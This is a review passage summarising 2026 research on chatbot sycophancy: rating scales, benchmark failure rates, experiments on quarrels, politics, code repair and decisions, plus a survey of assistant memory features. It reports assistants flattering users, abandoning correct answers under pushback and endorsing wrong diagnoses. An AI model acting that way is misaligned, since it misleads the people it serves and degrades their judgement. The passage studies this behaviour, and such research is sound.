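Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, avoid the need for a correct verdict by asking readers how a chatbot comes across. In three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The researchers began with 30 statements and kept the eight that worked best. These fall into three groups:

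- uncritical agreement, for example "Supported A's viewpoint", where A is the user
- obsequiousness, for example "Showed excessive flattery"
- excitement, for example "Appeared excited to engage with A"

Chatbots with instructions to flatter scored higher on all three than chatbots with instructions to challenge the user.

The scale shows which features readers tell apart, whereas ELEPHANT's categories came from theory. The scale also helps explain why sycophancy can be popular. Readers associated excitement with good qualities and obsequiousness with bad ones, and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic.

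However, the scale doesn't separate deserved from undeserved agreement. A chatbot that rightly supports someone against a bullying landlord would score high on uncritical agreement. The raters also read other people's conversations, and flattery may be easier to notice when it is aimed at someone else.

### Rates for models of late 2026

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in September 2026. Another language model played a user who sent five messages and kept pressing for a particular answer. An AI judge then checked whether the assistant had given in, overpraised the user or slanted its advice. Grok 4.6 failed in 26% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6-Astra in 27%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 42%, GLM 5.3 in 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. Ordinary users should see lower rates, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and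 favoured those in which a DeepSeek model had already failed. About 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply, so tests with a single prompt would miss most of them.

A system prompt that put accuracy first cut the failure rate sharply, to 3% for GPT-6-Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the replies often became cold, and in a separate set of scenarios about responding to the user's feelings and choices, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. Instructing Gemini to be both accurate and proportionately warm lowered its sycophancy to 25% without making it colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

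In a study published in November 2026, Klem and Peters sent the same ELEPHANT prompts through the consumer apps and the developer interface, which most studies use, to see how much the two differ. The table shows the share of results counted as socially sycophantic, combining the benchmark's four measures.

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
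| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four assistants were clearly more sycophantic in the app than through the developer interface. The companies may request a warmer tone in their system prompts, but the study could not identify the cause. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app, mainly because the app took both sides of a quarrel in 43% of cases, compared with 82% through the developer interface. The totals include sympathy and gentle wording, so they overstate how often the replies were bad.

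Model rankings also change from test to test. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), an August comparison of 17 models, reports sycophancy rates of 11% for Gemini models, 12% for GPT models and 40% for Mistral models. Gemini had the lowest rate of these three families, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest in the September test. The two tests used different model versions and measured different behaviour, so neither shows which company's assistant is the most sycophantic.

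The August comparison also found less sycophancy in more capable models, the opposite of the early finding about size. But newer models as a group have not clearly improved. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), published in July, plots sycophancy against release date and shows a slight rise since 2024, small enough to be due to chance.

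## What an agreeable assistant does to people's judgement

Frequent agreement from an assistant would do little harm if people discounted what it told them. To find out whether they do, researchers have randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable assistants and recorded what they believed, chose or produced. The results vary widely. Agreement clearly changed how people saw their own quarrels and had smaller effects on their political views. But in the broadest test, chatting with an ordinary assistant made people's choices more moderate, even though the assistant was measurably sycophantic.

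### Personal quarrels

Cheng and colleagues, who measured the action endorsement rate, also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their planned analyses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined they were the poster in one of four dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit readers had blamed the poster each time, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants didn't know the readers' verdict. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what "they" had done. In the third experiment, people recalled a real quarrel they had had and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The endorsing chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do.

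Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the endorsed group scored than the criticised group.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
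| Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The percentages compare each gap with the criticised group's average, so they depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same 2.04-point gap would be about 89% instead of 62%. The gaps in points are easier to interpret. The live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, produced the smallest effects, and its effect on willingness to repair was only half a point.

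These ratings all record intentions stated straight after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether participants had apologised a week later. The closest evidence of behaviour is an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. In the criticised group, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the endorsed group. One possible reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

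Neither changing the tone of the reply nor knowing that it came from an AI protected people. In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like, but endorsement had much the same effect in both. In the second, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, when an AI had written all of them. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and thought it worse, but it influenced their judgement about as much. With only about 200 people in each combination, these experiments could have missed a modest protective effect, but not a large one.

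Endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Many participants described the chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was repeating their own view.

The main weakness of the design is that it compared a group that received approval with one that received disapproval, so the gap combines the effects of being supported and being criticised. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. They also had no group that received no advice. The experiments therefore show how much difference it makes whether an assistant endorses or criticises people, but not whether people would have been better judges of themselves if they hadn't asked.

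*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral assistant, which set out several perspectives without taking sides. In a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that much of the gap in the earlier experiments may have come from the criticism. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right oneself.

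### The exchange in *Science*

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that the experiments show a causal effect but questioned the human responses used as a baseline. Meng's main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter one another. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

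Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human comparison for an assistant depends on the role people expect it to play. Users treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, so no single comparison is perfect. They had used the judgement of outsiders with no stake in the quarrel. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

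Meng's objection is mainly about how much more sycophantic assistants are than people. It applies less to the experiments, where the researchers decided which reply each participant saw and compared the two groups directly. Even if friends were just as flattering as chatbots, endorsement would still have made participants surer of themselves than criticism did, though the problem would be less specific to AI.

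### Political opinions

People usually have less personally at stake in a political argument than in a quarrel with a friend, and the effects on their views were smaller. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, others with one instructed to question them or one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

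Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are small, but they followed one brief chat on a subject many Americans have argued about for years.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The experiment therefore shows what a deliberately sycophantic chatbot can do, but provides little evidence that the ordinary version was polarising people about gun control.

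The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested why the agreeable chatbots had an effect. Some chatbots used facts to support or challenge the participant, and others used none. Participants' attitudes became more extreme after talking to a supportive chatbot than after talking to a challenging one, but only when the chatbots used facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

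Sycophancy is harder to spot when it takes the form of selected facts rather than praise. A user can easily notice "What a thoughtful position!" and ignore it, but five accurate facts chosen because they support the user's side look like research, and the user can't see which facts the chatbot left out.

### Learning and problem solving

One-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this with 557 people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They used a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to find the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the real rule is "any three rising numbers", but someone guesses "three even numbers, each two more than the last". If a chatbot offers only examples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, every example also fits the real rule, so none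 can show that the guess is wrong.

The examples can even make the person more confident. Imagine that one in ten of the sequences allowed by the real rule also fits the person's guess. Someone who takes the examples to be a random selection should think each matching one ten times as likely if the guess is right:

new odds = old odds × 10

Someone who starts by giving a wrong guess odds of 1 to 99 will put them at about 10 to 1 after seeing three examples. Their reasoning is sound, but they wrongly assume that the examples were selected at random, when the chatbot chose them to match the guess.

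The experiment compared an ordinary GPT chatbot with versions that gave confirming or disconfirming feedback. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, cites the result as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

The largest effect on performance comes from a small programming study. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models, each with four planted errors, such as unbalanced data. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes per model and used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

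The researchers scored each repaired model from 0%, meaning no better than the faulty original, to 100%, meaning as good as a fully corrected version. Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the more sycophantic one. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely, so neither average is precise, but the difference between them is too large to attribute to chance.

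The students' behaviour explains the gap. A student might decide that a model was too simple when it was too complex, and ask how to fix that. The sycophantic chatbot would agree with the wrong diagnosis and suggest a fix for it, which the student then applied. Bo and colleagues classed 47.4% of the interactions with the sycophantic chatbot as harmful over-reliance of this kind, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Students also stayed more confident in their false beliefs when they used the sycophantic chatbot. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference.

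The study probably overstates the gap in ordinary use. A separate model, which had seen the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. This made the less sycophantic chatbot more like a tutor with an answer sheet than an ordinary assistant. Students also had to write down their theories first and were encouraged to ask about them. In pilot tests, open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed so little about the user's beliefs that the two chatbots behaved alike.

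### Everyday decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested a much wider range of situations. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that economists had used in earlier research. Among other things, participants divided money between savings and shares, estimated a tax bill, decided how much to give a stranger and judged public policies. Most of the decisions affected what they were paid.

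For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made a final choice, either straight away or after a chat lasting up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some chats used a prompt meant to imitate consumer assistants. Others added an instruction to help the person feel confident about the way they were leaning. The researchers then calculated how far apart the two camps ended up:

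polarisation = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

Chatting with the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between people's views by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). Polarisation fell in ten of the 30 tasks and rose in only one, using a fairly lenient test of significance. If the assistant merely reinforced first impressions, the gap should have widened, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted more polarisation.

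The ordinary assistant flattered people in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was already leaning. The other 38% supported the other side, and the user may not have thought of some of them. Where a task had a correct answer, chatting made people's answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore argue that the information outweighed the flattery.

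Flattery still removed some of the benefit of the advice, but it did not leave people clearly worse off than if they had received none. The version with the extra instruction narrowed the gap less than the ordinary assistant did, and it left people about as polarised as if they had not chatted at all.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that any contact with a sycophantic assistant makes people more extreme. It is weaker evidence about decisions that involve someone's pride. One task was to decide how many hours to spend training two imaginary horses. Few people feel strongly about that, and they can easily change their minds. The researchers found no difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but even their moral tasks mostly concerned strangers and small sums rather than personal problems such as a rift with a sister.

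### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how one model behaved under test and how people responded to it. They used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with four personas:

- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy first, point out faulty reasoning and keep to its answer unless the user offered new evidence. It also had instructions to stay respectful.
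- The default persona had no extra instructions about its character.
- The soft-sycophantic persona looked for merit in the user's view and raised concerns very gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy and gave way when users pushed back.

All four personas did about equally well on general-knowledge questions that contained no hint of the user's opinion. The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a different answer. The objective persona finished with 81.9% of answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic one with 8.7%. The personas had the same knowledge, so the difference comes from how readily they gave up correct answers when the user disagreed.

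Two experiments with real people followed. In one, 200 Americans each talked with one persona about proposals for stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong pair of headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. They revised the emails after feedback from one persona, which was not allowed to rewrite anything for them.

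| | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average gain in email quality (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

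In the policy discussions, people rated the objective persona clearly lower for respect and satisfaction than each of the others. On five-point scales, it scored about 0.8 points below the default for respect and 0.6 below for satisfaction. People also trusted it about half a point less than the default. The two sycophantic personas did no better than the default on any of these ratings, perhaps because the default was already quite agreeable.

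People changed their opinion in 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas, but this measure counts hardening a view the same as softening it. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective persona and in 26% to 28% with the others. Naveed and Fain don't test that difference, but it is in the same direction as the gun-control results. People also lost confidence more often with the objective persona than with the default, although the overall difference between the four personas narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

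An AI grader that did not know which persona had given the feedback rated the emails slightly better after revision with every persona. The objective persona led people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but their final emails were no better. The tasks, such as telling a shop it had sent the wrong headphones, were easy for most adults, so a frank critic had little to correct.

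Naveed and Fain's main finding is an "accuracy–approval gap", in which the persona that best resisted pressure was the one people liked least. The evidence comes from separate tasks. A simulated user challenged the personas on factual questions, while people rated them after discussing matters of opinion. Nobody in the experiment preferred a wrong answer to a right one, and participants could not know which persona would hold firm on a factual question. Still, the study shows that user ratings can favour an assistant that is much less reliable under pressure.

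### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they compared the agreeable assistant with, and this explains much of the apparent disagreement.

| Experiment | Subject | Agreeable assistant compared with | Effect of the agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal quarrels | A critical one | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, supplementary study | Personal quarrels | A neutral one | No detectable change in blame or perspective-taking |
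| Rathje and colleagues, first study | Gun control | A chat about pets | Slightly more extreme and more certain |
| Bo and colleagues | Repairing code | One that corrected mistakes | Much less improvement |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 varied decisions | No chat | Less polarised with the ordinary assistant |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy and emails | An objective one and the default | No detectable change in how often opinions shifted or in writing quality |

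The two largest effects, on quarrels and on repairing code, come from comparisons with an assistant that told people they were wrong. Effects were smaller or absent in comparisons with a neutral assistant, an unrelated chat or no chat. An agreeable assistant can therefore be worse than a good critic but still better than no adviser. A company choosing how its product should behave needs to know how agreement compares with criticism. For someone deciding whether to consult an assistant at all, the relevant comparison is with no advice.

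The subject also matters. People who ask about a quarrel usually give only their own side, and they have a strong interest in being told they behaved well. In the code-repair study, the novices didn't know enough to recognise a bad suggestion. By contrast, people have heard many of the arguments about plastic bags before, and they have no reputation to defend when they work on an economics puzzle.

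Small experiments can miss real effects. As a rule of thumb, a study comparing two groups of *n* people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, in standard deviations:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

With about 50 people per persona, each of Naveed and Fain's experiments could reliably detect only effects of 0.56 or more, which is fairly large. The threshold in the policy study was somewhat lower because each person held three discussions. The gun-control experiment had about 270 people per group, so its threshold was 0.24. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400 people per group. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in opinion change, which rules out a dramatic effect of sycophancy but not one as small as those in the political experiments.

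For the emails, the results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.2 points on a 0-to-5 scale between the default and any other persona. A difference of that size would be about two-thirds of the average gain from all the feedback, which was 0.3 points.

### Whether people like agreement or dislike the way assistants disagree

Several experiments found that people prefer agreeable assistants. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people whom the assistant endorsed rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than those whom it criticised. They also had more trust in its competence and integrity, and in two of the experiments they were about 13% more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels, and then pick one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant,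 compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

Other results suggest that people's liking for agreement has a limit. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. In Naveed and Fain's study, adding flattery to the default did not raise ratings. These findings are consistent with people disliking contradiction but being satisfied with how much ordinary assistants already agree with them. If so, a company would lose approval by making its assistant more critical and gain nothing by making it more sycophantic, so it would have little incentive to change anything.

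It is harder to tell whether people object to the disagreement itself or to the way assistants express it. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their prompts changed both at once. Their objective persona disagreed more and may also have sounded colder, despite instructions to be respectful. The choice experiment has the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three assistants the same instructions on tone, but they also used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, so some people may have missed the kindness more than the agreement.

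The best evidence on this point comes from the experiment that varied warmth and endorsement separately. Endorsement raised ratings of quality, while a warm tone had no detectable effect on them, which suggests that people like agreement for its own sake. However, endorsement increased trust in the assistant's integrity less when the tone was warm, so a friendly manner may partly make up for criticism, though this result only just reached significance. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI. By contrast, Rathje and colleagues found that validation, not a friendly selection of facts, made people enjoy the conversation.

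On balance, people seem to value agreement itself, but better delivery could make disagreement more acceptable. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that researchers at MIT are studying both. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, where a model moves its answer towards the user's estimate, from verbal sycophancy, where it adds flattery or reassurance. Their experiment, still under way, varies both kinds in the assistant's answers and examines how this affects the quality of people's decisions.

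Users are poor judges of how biased an assistant is. Participants in the political experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. When an assistant shares a person's opinions, it can easily seem to be stating facts.

### Effects over three weeks

Almost all of these experiments measured effects within an hour. Myra Cheng told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, a loss that would take much longer to show. The longest experiment on sycophancy to date, the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues, ran for three weeks in early 2026 with 1,364 Americans.

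Participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in four sessions a week, and a fourth group had no AI conversations. They chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations where the user was considering or had already taken a questionable step, so that uncritical support could do some harm. Again, the results may overstate the effect on people who mostly use an assistant for things like recipes.

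People in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to their assistant as to close friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

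Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard against which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a separate one-off experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked it through enough.

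Several of the feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt no less understood by them. The group's intellectual humility (readiness to accept that they might be wrong) did not fall. Mood was no better or worse than with the other assistants, as in some other experiments of similar length. These results are reassuring about three weeks of use, but a change in time spent with friends might take months to develop.

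Most of the effects did not build up, although the paper's title refers to effects "over time". The greater inclination to consult the AI appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken after each session, only people's feeling that the AI understood them increased over the three weeks, and it increased in the neutral group too, though more slowly. The finding on social satisfaction is also less secure than the one on advice, because the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure and a comparison between two AI groups can't show whether flattery lowered it or neutral conversations raised it.

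The sycophantic assistant made people feel increasingly understood, even though the researchers reset the chat history for each conversation, so it had no record of earlier sessions.

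## Why answers stay generic despite memory and settings

Good advice often depends on facts about the person asking. Generic answers were already a common complaint in 2024, and companies have since given their assistants more ways to store such facts. These features help in some cases, but many stored facts never affect the reply, and some that do are out of date or irrelevant.

### Advice for a typical person

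If the context contains nothing about the user, the assistant will most likely give advice that suits the kind of person who usually sends such a request. For example, a woman who types "Make me a weekly exercise plan" with no other details might get three gym sessions, two runs and two rest days. That plan is sensible for a healthy adult with a gym membership, but it may not suit her.

Suppose she adds that she is 58, has a sore knee, owns two dumbbells and can spare 20 minutes a day. Those details make the reply much less likely to suggest running or gym machines, and more likely to suggest short, gentle sessions at home.

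Now suppose she gives no details, but the assistant has a stored note from March that she is training for a half-marathon. She stopped training in June, when she hurt her knee. The assistant may propose four runs a week, which is worse for her than the generic plan.

A question about injuries would have avoided the problem. In principle, an assistant should ask before answering when:

chance that the answer changes the plan × benefit of the better plan > cost of an extra message

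Suppose three in ten users need a different plan, and the right plan is worth ten times the bother of an extra message. The expected benefit of asking is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with a bother of 1, so the assistant should ask.

Standard preference training may discourage assistants from asking questions before they answer. Raters who compare single replies see a complete plan next to a question, but not the better plan that the question would have led to. Raters who didn't write the request also can't tell when a plan ignores a personal detail, such as the user's sore knee. This would explain why assistants so often answer immediately, but it is inferred from how the training works and hasn't been tested.

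### Planning a long-term goal without memory

*Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (Wang and Liu, December 2025) reports on 14 people who each planned a long-term goal with ChatGPT and talked about the experience. Their ages ranged from 20 to over 80, and their goals included losing weight, touring Japan and learning to make films.

Participants valued the structure of the plans. One said that dividing a big goal into small tasks "gave me a sense of control". But they often found them generic and idealised. One called the result "just an outline" and wanted it to take account of how much free time they really had. Another complained, "It never asks me how many people", although the number would have changed the whole plan.

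ChatGPT did ask questions when users told it to. The person planning the Japan trip called the first plan very general and told ChatGPT to ask more detailed questions. ChatGPT asked them and then produced a day-by-day itinerary. Another participant needed twelve prompts to develop a fitness plan, supplying their age, schedule and fitness level along the way.

Missing information only partly explained the generic answers. Wang and Liu report that plans often ignored personal constraints even when users had supplied them. One traveller, whose flight landed at 10 pm, said ChatGPT "still planned as if daytime".

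The researchers provided the ChatGPT accounts and switched memory off so that earlier chats could not influence the replies. The study therefore shows what people get when ChatGPT can use only the current conversation, and doesn't test whether memory makes plans less generic. Eleven of the 14 participants used at least one prompt template from the researchers. The opening template contained only a goal and a few words about the user's situation, which makes a general plan more likely.

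### Four ways to personalise replies

*Custom instructions* contain only what the user has written, and they normally apply to every new chat. The user can read and edit all of them, so they are the easiest form of personalisation to check. They go out of date if the user forgets to change them, and an instruction written for one purpose can affect unrelated requests. For example, "I'm training for a half-marathon" might lead to metaphors about running in a cover letter.

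*Tone presets* let the user choose a tone, such as friendlier or more direct, from a menu. A preset contains no facts about the user, so it can make an exercise plan blunter or more cheerful but not more suitable.

*Saved memories* are short, separate notes, such as "User is vegetarian", that ChatGPT can save at the user's request or unprompted. *PersistBench* (2026) cites system prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which suggest that these products usually add stored memories to the context at the start of every conversation. A note about running shoes may therefore be present when the user asks about tax. Users can read the list and delete items, but according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (autumn 2026), deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory saved from it.

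*Retrieval from past chats* uses conversations that the user never asked the assistant to remember. ChatGPT searches them only when they seem likely to improve a reply. This avoids filling the context with irrelevant facts, but the search can miss something important. Retrieval is also harder to inspect, because ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers may omit details, and the sources it sometimes lists below a reply may not include everything that influenced the reply.

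Users can correct the summary or select "Don't mention this again". That option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up, but leaves the original chat or file in place. To remove a fact completely, users have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other copies, including those in files and connected apps.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory has moved from individual notes towards a summary that updates itself. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, the saved memories introduced in April 2024 tended to go stale. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home in California asks for takeaway food and gets places open at 5 am in Singapore. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats to keep ChatGPT's memory current. The June 2026 version can change "You're going to Singapore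 in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

OpenAI's own tests show clear progress. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these scores:

| OpenAI's test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

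Even after the improvement, ChatGPT failed to follow the user's preferences in nearly three out of ten tests. OpenAI chose the test cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

The new system also gives users less precise control. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the change disrupted their work because they had relied on saved memories as fixed settings. Some users can switch back to the older list.

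Claude's memory became available to all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*. In August, Anthropic extended it to Cowork, its tool for longer tasks. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) reports that Claude now adds topics to its memory during a chat instead of summarising it afterwards.

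Claude differs from ChatGPT mainly in how it treats sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* states that Claude doesn't store information about subjects such as health or beliefs unless the user turns this on. OpenAI's help page warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that users share. Claude's default protects privacy, but it could make an exercise plan less suitable, because a bad knee is health information. Unless the woman in the example had changed the setting, she might have to mention her knee in every new chat.

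Gemini can draw on the widest range of personal data. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes its Personal Intelligence feature, which can use emails, files, photos, contacts, calendar events and location, along with inferences from them. ChatGPT can also use connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
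| Main sources | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Memory shared by chat and Cowork, plus a separate search of past chats | Past chats and connected Google services |
| What users can inspect | A summary or a list of saved items, and some of the sources behind a reply | Remembered topics, which they can edit or delete | Memory settings, chat history and activity pages |
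| Private mode | Temporary chat, which adds nothing to memory but can use existing memories | Incognito chat, which neither uses nor adds memories | Temporary chat, which adds nothing to memory |

### Facts that never reach the reply

Storing a fact doesn't guarantee that the assistant will use it. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a November study with simulated users, tested how often assistants used stored facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash used them in 81% of conversations, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 75%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 57% and GPT-6-luna in 40%. The same facts came up in 11% to 28% of conversations without memory, so memory accounts for only part of these figures. Some facts have no bearing on the conversation, so the ideal rate is below 100%.

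*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that many models didn't bring up known preferences unprompted when writing open-ended replies, which is the most natural test. Even capable models did much worse as users' histories grew longer and they expressed their preferences less directly. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also found that models had trouble with implicit information and with preferences that changed.

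### When preferences change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models rely on outdated preferences. It uses six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users, with an average of about 4,300 turns per user. A model must choose which of five replies best suits the user's current preferences. In one case, a user who enjoys discussing ideas through questions becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the change in preference, and one of the wrong replies matches her old preference.

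The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Two newer models answered 200 of the questions about changed preferences, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%. These scores would be too low as estimates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that five other models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history. Fewer than one in ten candidate questions were kept.

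The outdated preference made up 29.2% of wrong answers, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors had been spread evenly, and all 25 models showed this excess. Accuracy on changed preferences was on average only 2.7 percentage points lower than on unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty therefore came from working out what the user wanted at all, rather than from failing to notice a change.

When the researchers gave the two newer models only the relevant conversations, adding one sentence that explicitly said a preference had changed raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The woman with the half-marathon note would probably get better answers by saying "I've stopped running" than by only mentioning her knee.

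Searching the history did not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten retrieved turns, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking turns at random would have (22.1%). Such searches look for text that resembles the question, so a request for an exercise plan is unlikely to retrieve a chat about paying for a knee operation, which may never mention exercise.

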